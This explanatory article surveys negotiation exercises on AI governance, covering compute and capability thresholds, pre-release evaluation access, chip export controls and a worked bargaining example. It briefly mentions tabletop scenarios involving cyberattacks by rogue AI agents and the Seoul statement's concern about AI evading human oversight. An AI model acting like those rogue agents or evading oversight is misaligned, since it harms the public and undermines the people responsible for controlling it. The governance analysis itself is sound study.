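# Negotiation exercises on AI risk thresholds, evaluation access and dual-use technology

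## What a negotiation exercise is and what is being bargained over

A negotiation exercise is a structured role-play in which two or more parties, each with its own instructions, try to reach an agreement. Teachers of law and diplomacy have used such exercises for decades. More recently, universities, research institutes and arms-control groups have applied them to artificial intelligence. The players represent governments or AI companies and try to agree on when a system is too dangerous, who may test it, or how to treat a technology with both civilian and military uses. Some organisers hope to discover workable agreements, some want to find out why agreements fail, and some mainly want the players to learn or to meet. Sceptics doubt that role-players behave enough like rival governments for the results to apply to real negotiations.

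On 27 April 2026, students from American University in Washington negotiated over a fictional treaty on AI in nuclear command systems. Erath (2026) describes the exercise in *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation*. Five teams represented the five nuclear-weapon states that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises. Each team received a draft of the treaty and role instructions that set out its country's position, the outcomes it wanted and the red lines it could not cross. The delegations met separately, then together, and spent most of the first joint session on formal statements. After consulting their "national authorities" again, they began to bargain but got stuck on verification. The draft let each state choose from a menu of ways to reassure the others. Some teams liked this flexibility, while others thought it made cheating too easy. The American team wanted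 strict checks, and the Chinese team wanted to tie the treaty to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. A late compromise would have made several means of verification compulsory but left states some choice among them. The teams showed interest but did not agree to it, and time ran out after two and a half hours without a treaty.

All five teams agreed at the start that a human should stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. In the debrief afterwards, most participants thought extra time would not have closed the gap.

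### Four formats

Exercises on AI vary a good deal in form, and some contain no bargaining at all.

Scored negotiation games are the most structured exercises. Teachers have used one called Harborco, about a licence for a deep-water port, since at least the 1980s. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Harborco*, a development consortium needs the support of at least four of five other parties, including environmentalists, labour unions and rival ports. The six parties bargain over five issues, among them the treatment of environmental damage and hiring preferences for union labour, and a game manager holds periodic votes. Points measure how much each outcome is worth to each player. A similar Harvard game on genetically modified seeds has a confidential points sheet for each of six roles and a minimum score below which a player should refuse a deal.

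Because the designer sets the points, they know which deals are possible. In *Scorable Games*, Susskind (1985) counted 55 agreements in Harborco that meet the minimum conditions for approval, only nine of which satisfy all six parties. An instructor can therefore tell a group which deals it missed. Susskind also warned that players may seek an agreement because agreements score well, whereas real negotiators have a strong motive to get the most for themselves.

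In free-form role-play, opposing teams negotiate without points. Examples are the April exercise and Harvard's *Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* (2019), a course exercise for teams playing China, Russia and the United States. Students had to advance their country's interests plausibly but did not have to imitate the officials then in office. The American team chose who had won the 2020 presidential election, and the Chinese team could decline to negotiate. Before the first session, each team wrote a memo on what it would ask for, offer and perhaps threaten, based on how well its country would fare if the talks failed. The instructors graded effort and thought rather than whether the teams reached a deal, which reduces the pressure to agree that worried Susskind. The drawback of having no points is that if the talks collapse, nobody can look up whether a deal was possible.

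Many of the best-known AI exercises are one-sided, with all participants belonging to the same government. They are tabletop exercises, meaning facilitated discussions in which participants respond to a scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members dealing with cyberattacks by criminals who had exploited a state-backed AI model. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council responded to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants.

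Participants in these sessions argue, sometimes forcefully, about what their own side should do. But no opposing side can refuse an offer or make a counter-offer, so the sessions involve no bargaining between rivals. They can show how officials might form a negotiating position, but little about what would happen to that position in talks with a rival.

The last format is role-play inside a track 2 dialogue, which is a series of talks between non-officials from rival countries, often with their governments' knowledge. A former senior US official described one such role-play to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). American and Chinese experts played out an incident between "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land" in which one side's weapon killed the other's pilot because of an algorithm's mistake. They quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation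 unless the two militaries had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency. According to the official, the role-play was meant to persuade the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough. The bargaining took place outside the role-play, as the experts worked on shared definitions, a voluntary code of conduct and standards for testing military AI. This is one unnamed American's recollection, and a Chinese participant might remember the session differently.

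### The terms of bargaining

A house sale illustrates the vocabulary. Suppose a seller has a firm offer of $400,000 from someone else, and the buyer could get an equally good house nearby for $430,000. These are their no-deal alternatives, meaning what each gets if the talks fail. Negotiation textbooks use the term BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The seller will not go below $400,000 and the buyer will not go above $430,000. Any price in that range, called the bargaining zone, is at least as good for both as walking away. If the house nearby cost only $395,000, there would be no zone, and even skilled negotiators could not reach a deal on price alone.

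People rarely bargain on price alone, though. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, gives the example of a seller who does not care about the curtains but wants to stay until the school year ends, and a buyer who would love the curtains and can easily wait. Trading the curtains for a later moving date is issue linkage, which means conceding on one issue in return for a gain on another. A complete agreement that settles the price, the curtains and the moving date is a package.

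Linkage can open a zone where none existed. In the case with the $395,000 house nearby, suppose that staying until summer is worth $10,000 to the seller and costs the buyer $1,000. If the deal includes the stay, the seller will accept $390,000 or more and the buyer will pay up to $394,000.

The same terms apply to states, but a government is much less certain of its alternative than a house-seller who can read a rival offer. It has to guess how it would fare without an agreement on AI, and its ministries may disagree.

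### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is an agreed level of computing power, capability or estimated harm that triggers a set response. The response can range from a report to a regulator to a ban. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

The most common kind of threshold uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews why this measure is popular. Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, and compute depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can count it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that a developer knows the compute budget before training starts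 but often learns what the model can do only afterwards.

The drawback of a compute threshold is that it measures capability only indirectly. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold lets through steadily more capable models. Scholefield and colleagues cite suggestions for revising the threshold, ranging from once a year to every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count compute used after a model's initial training.

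Legislators have nonetheless converged on a few numbers. The figures below come from Scholefield and colleagues, the National Law Review on California's law, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and GCSP's July 2026 opinion article, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. The GCSP article's entries for Asia and for the federal draft are approximate.

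| Rule or proposal | Training compute, in operations | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10²⁵ | in force | Scholefield and colleagues |
| California, SB 53 | above 10²⁶; strictest duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million a year | in force | National Law Review |
| New York, RAISE Act | same models as California | takes effect 1 January 2027 | MultiState |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | roughly 10²⁶, alongside capability and social impact | law, with a decree | GCSP |
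| China, TC260 framework | near 10²⁶ | framework from a standards committee | GCSP |
| Great American AI Act (US Congress) | comparable | discussion draft, June 2026 | GCSP |
| Researchers' and campaigners' treaty proposals | 10²¹ to 10²⁵ | proposals only | Scholefield and colleagues |

The thresholds differ widely in which models they cover. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts it above the European threshold and below the Californian one. GPT-2, a 2019 model, took about 2 × 10²¹, so the strictest treaty proposal would have covered even that.

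The consequences of crossing a threshold vary as much as the thresholds themselves, so two delegations could agree on a number and still disagree about what should happen when a developer exceeds it. California's law requires developers to disclose safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's will allow 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. One of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would move all development above 10²³ operations into a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

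A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as whether it can meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. That is closer to what governments fear, but it depends on immature tests. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the score. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be useless to an actual bomb-maker. Negotiators then have to decide whether the burden of proof falls on the government that wants to stop a model or the developer that wants to release it.

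Harm-based thresholds are defined by the outcome to be prevented. California's law includes one, set at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Few people would object to preventing that, but someone has to estimate before release how likely a given model is to cause it, and two honest experts can differ enormously. In practice the three kinds of threshold are used together. Compute is a first filter, the models it catches get capability tests, and the harm threshold describes what both are meant to prevent.

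At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They named two sorts of capability that could pose severe risks: helping non-state actors to get chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, published by the UK government as a host of the summit, describes this as a first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. But the ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The statement contains no figures and does not say what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. The United States is among the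 signatories, but China, which took part in the discussions in Seoul, is not.

### Evaluation access

Evaluation access is an outside party's right to test an AI model or see test results. A regulator might read the developer's own results, put its own questions to the model, or examine the model's internal parameters, with the developer disclosing more at each step.

The most prominent current rule on pre-release testing is a US executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public sees it. The director of the National Security Agency decides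 which models count, using a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The United States therefore also has a capability threshold now, but it is not public and concerns cyberattack, not biology or loss of control. The order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing or pre-approval requirement.

The 30-day figure was itself bargained over. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The number of days was one item in what amounts to a package in which the government gets an early look and the companies get confidentiality, protection for their intellectual property and an assurance that the framework is not a permit system. An exercise designer could use those issues almost unchanged.

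Arrangements elsewhere are patchier. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on the most capable general-purpose models. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organisation Concordia, has a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. In the United Arab Emirates, the company G42 has a framework under which scrutiny rises with capability. The GCSP article finds a shared instinct across all these that dangerous capabilities should be tested for "by someone", but there is real disagreement about who that should be. When the developer does the testing, governments, like Shamir and colleagues' European officials, have no independent way to check the company's account of its own model. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes to build the expertise for such checks, but the British institute has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

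None of these arrangements gives the US or Chinese government a right to test the other country's models, so a US–China exercise on evaluation access would have no existing right to build on.

### Dual-use technology

Dual-use technology has civilian uses and also military or harmful ones. AI as a whole is dual-use, but negotiators mostly argue about two of its components, chips and model weights.

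Advanced chips are the easier of the two to control. Belfield compares them with the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters restrict. Each of those goods has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. A few governments can therefore decide who gets the best hardware, which they do through export controls (rules on what companies may sell abroad and to whom). Belfield proposes using access to chips as a reward, so that only countries with a certified system of AI regulation could import the most advanced ones.

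Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model, and a thief can copy the file without removing the original. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably keep out criminal gangs, but keeping out a hostile state is harder. Some developers also publish their weights on purpose. In the second turn of Shamir and colleagues' scenario, a rival released an openly downloadable model of equal ability with few safeguards, and officials lost their leverage over the first developer.

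Chips are also the topic most likely to lead to issue linkage, because one side has something the other badly wants. A negotiation about safety can quickly become one about trade. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the Chinese side sought to reverse US limits on technology transfers, according to China-US Focus.

### What rivalry adds

Friendly governments would settle most of this through technical committees, given time. Rivals have a further problem because a limit constrains only the side that complies. A country that stops training at 10²⁶ operations gives up whatever it would have gained beyond that point, and it benefits only if the other side stops too. The level of the limit also affects the two sides differently. A limit that only the leader can reach restrains only the leader, while a low one may keep the follower in second place.

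When chip exports are traded for commitments on testing, whichever side acts first takes a risk. An exporter that relaxes its controls in return for a promise on testing cannot get the chips back if the buyer breaks the promise, and a buyer that opens its laboratories first has no guarantee that the chips will arrive.

Checking compliance would ease both worries, but inspection reveals secrets, which is an old problem with dual-use technology. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying the ban on biological weapons over concerns about proprietary information. The American students' role instructions in April included the same conflict. Congress would expect robust verification of everyone else, and American industry would need protection from foreign inspectors.

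## The case that exercises can find workable agreements

Two governments can fail to agree even when an agreement exists that would suit both. Each has a rough idea of what it wants and keeps part of that secret. Neither has compared all the possible packages, and each would have to guess how the other values them. Some designers of negotiation exercises think talks often fail for this reason and that an exercise can help. Once somebody has written down the issues, the options and what each option is worth to each party, finding the packages that everyone would accept is mostly arithmetic.

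The approach comes from negotiation analysis, a field that owes most to the Harvard economist Howard Raiffa and that David Lax and James Sebenius developed further. Their book *The Manager as Negotiator* explains that people negotiate when some of their interests conflict and they want a joint course of action that beats what each could do otherwise. Sebenius says negotiation analysts ask how a move would change each party's idea of the bargaining zone, and look for gains that the parties have missed. They make little use of game theory's solutions, which tend to single out one outcome as rational.

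In *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, Raiffa sets game theory aside because it assumes that players reason perfectly and know the probabilities governing one another's private information. His typical negotiator is a company vice-president who knows he has a problem but is unsure what he could do about it, what his rivals want, or whether they have noticed the problem.

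### Why negotiators miss good packages

Raiffa blames much of the trouble on negotiators' instructions. A committee of ministries or agencies usually writes them, and each member guards its own concern. The committee can most easily avoid conflict by choosing an opening position that gives every member what it asked for. The negotiator then knows the demands, but not how far the government would retreat on one in return for progress on another, and has to consult the government when the other side suggests a trade. The other negotiator has the same difficulty, so the two exchange positions and explore very little.

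Raiffa cites a laboratory study by Mayer that tested the simplest form of this. A negotiator answered to two bosses, one who cared about money and one who cared about time, and was told to balance their interests. That instruction kept the negotiator from pursuing an outside deal that delighted one boss and slightly annoyed the other, even though such a deal might have been the best available, with some compensation between the two bosses afterwards.

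Dividing the work among specialists can have the same effect. Raiffa imagines a negotiation over 100 issues, split into four groups of 25 by field, such as economics and security. Each working group looks for a balanced deal in its own field, and nobody asks whether one country would accept a loss on economics for a gain on security. He would have each group report a range of efficient deals instead of settling on one. A deal is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The chief negotiators would then choose among these deals, considering all the fields together.

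Some governments never start talks because they cannot picture a compromise better than an uncertain future without one. For these cases, Raiffa proposes that neutral analysts search for possible compromises beforehand. They would study both sides' interests, forecast what will happen without an agreement, invent new options, and draw up efficient packages to tempt the parties to the table. He suggests the Israeli-Palestinian and Cyprus disputes as candidates.

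Lawrence Susskind, the designer of Harborco, has used role-play for much the same purpose with people in a real dispute. *A Role for Simulations in Public Policy Disputes* (Susskind and Dolin, 1992) describes a 23-hour simulation of an American energy crisis in November 1988, which brought together many of the groups that were fighting over national energy policy. The organisers wanted to show them that they could break the deadlock if they negotiated differently. According to Susskind and Dolin, the simulation was part of the reason the groups agreed to sponsor a broad effort to find a consensus on energy strategy. Susskind is not a neutral judge of his own method, and the groups had agreed only to seek a consensus. Still, the participants were the actual disputants, and they left with a new joint project.

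### Putting numbers on interests

To search for packages, an analyst needs a list of issues, a few options for each issue, and a score for how much each party values each option.

Spector (1993), in *Supporting Negotiations*, describes how analysts obtained estimates of both sides' preferences for American negotiating teams in the 1970s. Before talks in 1978 on US military bases in the Philippines, a facilitator helped the American team weigh the relative importance of the issues. For each issue, the team also rated how attractive each side's position and a possible compromise were. The team did this first for itself and then as it imagined the Philippine negotiators would. With both sets of numbers, the analyst Jacob Ulvila could compare whole packages and identify those that gave the two sides the most.

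People find it hard to produce such numbers without a reference point, so facilitators ask whether two judgments look right next to each other, or fix one judgment and ask for the rest in relation to it. They also describe a particular moment in the talks and ask for a judgment in that setting.

Role-play can supply the scores. Before a 1978 conference on oil tanker safety, the American team played the parts of its counterparts from 21 other countries to estimate what each cared about. The team used the same list of criteria for every country, with different weights. It picked out the issues most likely to cause quarrels, worked on compromises, and saw why one American strategy would probably not lead to an agreement. But Americans had supplied the preferences of all 22 countries, and Spector lists cultural bias in guesses about the other side among the method's known weaknesses.

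For a UN conference on environment and development, Spector worked from public statements instead. He coded how much the United States, the European Community and the developing countries' Group of 77 seemed to care about each criterion, on a five-point scale. He then calculated how far each would have to move to reach a compromise on funding, and found that the United States would have to move the furthest. He completed this analysis after the negotiation was over, so it is an explanation rather than a forecast.

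Scored games state in the role instructions how many points each option is worth. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) prints the instructions for a game in which language models bargain over five issues with four options each, or 1,024 possible deals. One party's private sheet gives 44 points for its favourite option on environmental and noise controls, 27 for the next best, and 3 and 0 for the others. Its best results on the other four issues are worth 26, 10, 10 and 10. A player with that sheet has information that Raiffa's diplomats lacked, and can see that giving up all three ten-point issues is worthwhile if it raises the score on environmental and noise controls from 3 to 44.

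Adding up points this way assumes that the value of one option does not depend on the others. That is doubtful for AI, since a strict threshold is worth little to a government that cannot check compliance. Spector responds to such complaints by saying that the totals should be used only to rank the packages, not as measurements. He adds that officials often learn more from building the model than from its results.

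### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A country that leads in AI and a country that follows bargain over a risk threshold, evaluation access and chip exports. The leader wants a strict threshold, thorough testing and no change to its export controls. The follower wants a looser threshold, lighter testing and relaxed export controls.

| Issue | Option | Leader's points | Follower's points |
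|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | strict | 30 | 0 |
| | moderate | 20 | 20 |
| | lax | 0 | 30 |
| Evaluation access | joint testing | 25 | 0 |
| | exchange of results | 20 | 20 |
| | none | 0 | 25 |
| Chip exports | controls kept | 45 | 0 |
| | controls partly eased | 25 | 30 |
| | controls fully eased | 0 | 45 |
| No deal | | 55 | 50 |

Either side would score 100 points if it got its way on everything. If the talks fail, the leader gets 55 points and the follower 50. The three issues, with three options each, make 27 possible packages. Five of these give both sides at least as many points as they would get without a deal, and those five form the bargaining zone.

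| Threshold | Access | Chip exports | Leader | Follower | Gains over no deal, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | exchange of results | partly eased | 65 | 70 | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| strict | exchange of results | partly eased | 75 | 50 | 20 × 0 = 0 |
| moderate | joint testing | partly eased | 70 | 50 | 15 × 0 = 0 |
| lax | exchange of results | kept | 65 | 50 | 10 × 0 = 0 |
| strict | none | partly eased | 55 | 55 | 0 × 5 = 0 |

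Three of these packages are inefficient. The one worth 70 to the leader and 50 to the follower is worse for the leader than 75/50 and no better for the follower. The 65/50 package is worse for the follower than 65/70 and no better for the leader, and 55/55 is worse than 65/70 for both. Only 65/70 and 75/50 are efficient.

The last column applies a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed for choosing among efficient deals. The rule multiplies the two sides' gains over their no-deal values and picks the package with the largest product. This works even though the two governments' points have no common unit, because if one side counted in points half the size, every product would double and the ranking would stay the same. The middle package, which takes the compromise option on every issue, has a product of 200. All the others have a product of zero, because each leaves one side with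 no gain over its no-deal value and so no reason to sign.

The Nash rule makes little difference here because only one package leaves both sides better off than no deal. If the delegations considered only the extreme options, such as strict or lax thresholds and full or no access, every package would be worth exactly 100 points to the two sides together. Their no-deal values add up to 105, so no agreement would be possible. The bargaining zone depends entirely on compromise options that are worth more than half of the full prize to each side, and someone has to think of those options before anyone can score them.

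The leader's chip controls matter most. If the leader keeps them in full, only one package is acceptable, and it gives the follower no gain. If the leader drops them altogether, no package is acceptable. Two delegations would therefore do better to start with chip controls than with the threshold.

A spreadsheet can list all 27 packages in a moment, so finding the middle one doesn't require players. People who favour scored exercises say players are useful because they object to scores that look wrong, come up with options the designer missed, and show whether people can actually reach the deal the calculation identifies.

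Even players who can see every payoff sometimes miss the agreement that would earn the most in total. *Partnership against Plastic Pollution* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023) is a teaching guide to a three-party game that goes back to Raiffa. Three environmental organisations can earn $110 million a year if they all work together. If one stays out, the other two earn $105 million, $75 million or $35 million, depending on which two they are. Some groups divide the $110 million equally, some divide it roughly by contribution, and in others two players side with each other and leave the third with as little as $5 million. In some groups a pair shuts the third player out, and the total is smaller. The guide describes these outcomes as typical but does not count how often each occurs. It advises players to agree early on a procedure and a standard of fairness.

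### Revising a single draft

Real governments will not share their score sheets, so someone has to look for the middle package without them. The usual method is the single-text procedure, in which a neutral person drafts a complete agreement and asks each party what is wrong with it, without asking anyone to accept it yet. The drafter revises the text and asks again, until no further change would help one party without hurting another. The parties then decide whether to accept the text as a whole.

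Raiffa saw a version of this firsthand. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, began in 1972 as a Cold War bridge between East and West, and representatives of twelve countries had to agree on its charter. At first they circulated rival proposals, which caused much confusion. Then they asked the British scientist Solly Zuckerman to combine the proposals into one working text with many points left open. The negotiators pushed for the changes they preferred on these points until everyone could accept the result. Only the location needed a vote. No part of the charter was final until the whole was, and the negotiators made most of the important concessions in informal meetings.

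In the invented example, suppose the first draft has a strict threshold, no evaluation access and partly eased chip controls. This draft is worth 55 to each side. The leader complains most about the lack of testing, and the follower about the threshold. If the drafter only adds an exchange of test results, the leader rises to 75 but the follower drops to 50. If the drafter only relaxes the threshold to moderate, the follower rises to 75 but the leader drops to 45, below its no-deal value. Each change alone is unacceptable to one side. If the drafter makes both in the same revision, the leader scores 65 and the follower 70, so both sides gain. Combining the changes this way is called issue linkage, and the drafter can find the combination by asking each side what it dislikes most, without seeing any scores.

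Drafters can also reach agreement by being vague. The institute's founders could not agree on the phrase "advanced societies" in its charter, so they wrote "modern societies", which nobody could define either. Raiffa calls this "creative obfuscation". It worked until a legal expert at the French foreign ministry asked what the phrase meant, which delayed the signing by three months. Vague wording is a bigger problem in a risk threshold than in a research institute's charter, because the developers and inspectors who apply the threshold need to know when a model has crossed it.

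### Designs in use

Arms control has produced several exercises that could serve as models for AI. Hopmann's *Arms Control on Cobia* is a negotiation among eight fictional countries that lasts about three hours. Two rival powers, Algo and Omne, are racing to develop a new chemical weapon and the means to deliver it by air across the mountains between them. Algo has a smaller ally in the race, and three nonaligned states fear what the weapon would do to their environment. The delegates try to agree on a ban on the weapon, or at least on testing it, and on some related issues. They must clear their moves with a foreign minister, usually played by the instructor, who sits in a nearby room. During the talks, the organisers can issue news bulletins announcing a crisis or an agreement in some other dispute.

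Hopmann's game has no points, so players look for a package by talking. Some of the issues turn out to be non-negotiable, and the delegates' success depends heavily on whether they can break the problem into parts and settle the negotiable ones. Hopmann also tells instructors that agreement comes more easily when the major powers are clear about their no-deal alternatives, and when the nonaligned states mediate and look neutral. He presents these as classroom lessons and gives no figures on how often groups succeed.

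A recent exercise on military AI also relies on breaking up the problem. *Global Governance*, a course syllabus (Dahinden, 2026), sets out a two-day simulation for students in Geneva on 19 and 20 May 2026, chaired by former ambassadors. It uses a Swiss foreign ministry method called diplomatic engineering, in which negotiators divide a complex dispute into precise sub-problems, make each as technical as they can, and solve them one after another with objective criteria. The students had to write a half-page summary of their mandate beforehand and a report afterwards. As a syllabus, the document contains no results.

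This method is in some tension with Raiffa's advice. Technical sub-problems are easier to discuss calmly, but if each group settles its own, the groups can't trade with each other. In the invented example, a working group that dealt only with chips would have nothing to offer the leader in return for easing its controls.

Other designers have written scores into arms control games. The K=1 Project's *Country Specific Student Instructions K=1 Simulation*, from Columbia University, gives India's team a running score that rises by one if China adds nuclear weapons, by one if Pakistan has more nuclear weapons than India, and by four after a terrorist attack. The other teams do not know these rules, though India may reveal them. Because the score depends partly on what rivals do, it is closer to an arms race than a fixed score sheet would be. Kelle ran a simulation on biological weapons, another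 dual-use problem, with 16 undergraduates at the University of Bath in 2006, and gave each country confidential instructions.

There is very little evidence on AI thresholds and testing. No published exercise seems to combine two opposing sides, a negotiation over either issue, complete role instructions and a report of the results. The April student exercise comes closest, since Erath describes both the instructions and the outcome, but it was not about thresholds or testing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives facilitators' observations from *Intelligence Rising*, a well-documented strategy game about the race for advanced AI, but they report patterns of play rather than a set of acceptable packages. A game by Contrary Research lists a testing treaty with China as a sample move, in which the two countries would test models together in exchange for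 openness about computing power. But the five teams submit their moves in secret and an AI game master decides what happens, so a treaty can result without any bargaining.

A 2026 project aims instead to test agreements that have already been drafted. Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University scheduled a session on their method for 7 July in Geneva. According to Bath Spa University's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), governments write AI policies and treaties without testing them under the conditions they will face, and no method exists for doing so. The proposed exercise would expose a treaty clause to hostile players, splits within coalitions and sudden shocks to see whether it holds. Participants would not all need to take part at the same time.

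This would be a sensible step after a search for packages. The middle package in the invented example looks good, but it might fail as soon as the follower received its chips and sent back incomplete test results. The idea is less new than the session's description implies, since some of the students in April had already criticized their draft treaty for making cheating too easy.

It is hard to tell from the public material how well the method works. The session's description contains no results. Auracelle AI Governance Labs' *E-AGPO / E-AGSO-HT Suite* lists three modules, each of which ends in an after-action report. The organisation promises open and auditable methods but releases the full scoring rules only to partners who sign a non-disclosure agreement. In one module, described in *Auracelle Orion v4* (Evans, 2026), the player faces a cyberattack over five turns, spends tokens to uncover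 hidden information, picks one of four responses each turn, and aims for a composite score of at least 0.50. This is a decision game with no other party to bargain with. The score also depends on weights that the designer chose, so a pass means that a policy meets the designer's standards.

### Are the answers only as good as the invented scores?

The same complaint applies to every scored game. A designer who makes up the scores also decides whether an agreement exists. Abdelnabi and colleagues are open about this in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), which uses a version of Harborco to test language models. They had a language model invent new disputes, then set the scores themselves so that each new game had about 55 workable deals, the same as the original. This is good practice for comparing language models, but it also shows that a designer can produce almost any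 number of workable deals, so the number is not evidence about a real dispute.

Defenders of the method reply that anyone who doubts a score can change it and see how the result changes. In the invented example, the leader values partly eased chip controls at 25 points. If that falls to 14, perhaps because its security officials think a partial easing gives away nearly as much as a full one, the middle package is worth only 54 to the leader, one point less than no deal. The packages that remain acceptable all leave the follower with exactly 50, so it gains nothing from any of them. By contrast, the follower's value for the same option could fall from 30 to 11 and the middle package would still benefit both sides. An analyst can vary the no-deal values in the same way. These tests cannot establish whether a deal exists, but they can show which estimate matters most, which in this example is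 how much the leader loses by easing its chip controls a little.

In *Is a Nuclear Deal with Iran Possible?*, Sebenius and Singh (2012) ordered the possible outcomes of the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, from a complete rollback to a large arsenal with missiles. They estimated how Washington and Tehran valued each outcome and what each expected if the talks failed. They concluded that, under assumptions they considered mainstream, there was probably no bargaining zone at the time.

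Pillar and Reardon published letters criticizing the analysis in 2013, and Sebenius and Singh responded in the same exchange. Paul Pillar objected that the conclusion followed directly from the assumption that Iran wanted a large nuclear arsenal above all else, and he saw no basis for that assumption. Sebenius and Singh answered that their method could accept other assumptions. Under their critics' view of Iran, they wrote, there should be a large bargaining zone if the United States dropped its threats and sanctions and offered security guarantees. They left readers to judge which view was more plausible. Both sides could therefore use the same diagram and reach opposite conclusions, and they could not settle which view of Iran was right by recalculating.

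Robert Reardon's criticism is harder to answer by changing scores. He argued that the single line of outcomes left out a second dimension, the strictness of inspections. Iran might keep a fairly advanced enrichment programme under inspections so thorough that the United States could detect any move towards a bomb and stop it. An analyst who only adjusts the values along the original line would not find that deal. The invented AI example has the same limitation. It contains no option for, say, advance notice of large training runs, so changing the numbers in the table would not reveal an agreement that depended on such notice.

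Reardon also thought the talks could change what each side wanted, because threats strengthen hard-liners and good offers help moderates. Sebenius and Singh doubted preferences would shift much in the time available, though they said their method could allow for such shifts.

By 2015 Iran and the major powers had a framework agreement, as Kitchen (2015) notes in a thesis that applies the same analysis to North Korea. This does not prove the critics right, because Sebenius and Singh had written only about the situation in 2012. They had urged Washington to make failed talks worse for Iran and a deal more attractive, and sanctions were already tightening as they wrote. The bargaining zone could therefore have existed all along or opened later.

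## The case that exercises show what breaks agreements

The United States and China would both gain from signing the middle package in the invented example, but the agreement could still collapse within a year if one of them trained a model in secret, stole the other's, or elected a leader who disliked the deal. A table of points leaves out these risks. Some designers therefore pay little attention to which package the players reach. They watch how talks stall and signed agreements fail, repeat the exercise with other people, and record the problems that recur. They want a list of obstacles that real negotiators could prepare for, so they can learn even from a game that ends badly.

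The longest record of this kind comes from Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the race for advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

### How Intelligence Rising works

The game began in July 2017 as free-form role-play at two catastrophic-risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. In 2019 a larger group spent five days turning it into a game with rules, and the designers moved it online during the pandemic.

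Players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. The designers tried adding other actors early on, but teams that had neither an AI laboratory nor authority over one found little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without seeing the others' choices. A team gets two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and decides how to divide its research effort. An American team that uses one action on winning the next election has only one left for everything else. Teams can keep their moves secret, in which case the facilitator works out the result privately.

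Research advances along a technology tree with four levels. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Products along the way create problems such as disinformation, which teams can use actions to reduce. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. A global stability score starts at seven out of ten and in some games has dropped to two or three by the fourth turn. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

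Dice rolls decide questions the facilitator can't, including whether a finished system is safe. If several teams finish one, each team rolls separately, and a single bad roll is enough for a bad ending. Suppose every system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. The chance that all of them are safe is 70 per cent with one system, 49 per cent with two, and about 34 per cent with three. A team that steals a rival's research and completes its own system on the last turn therefore makes things worse for everybody, even if it is as careful as the team it stole from.

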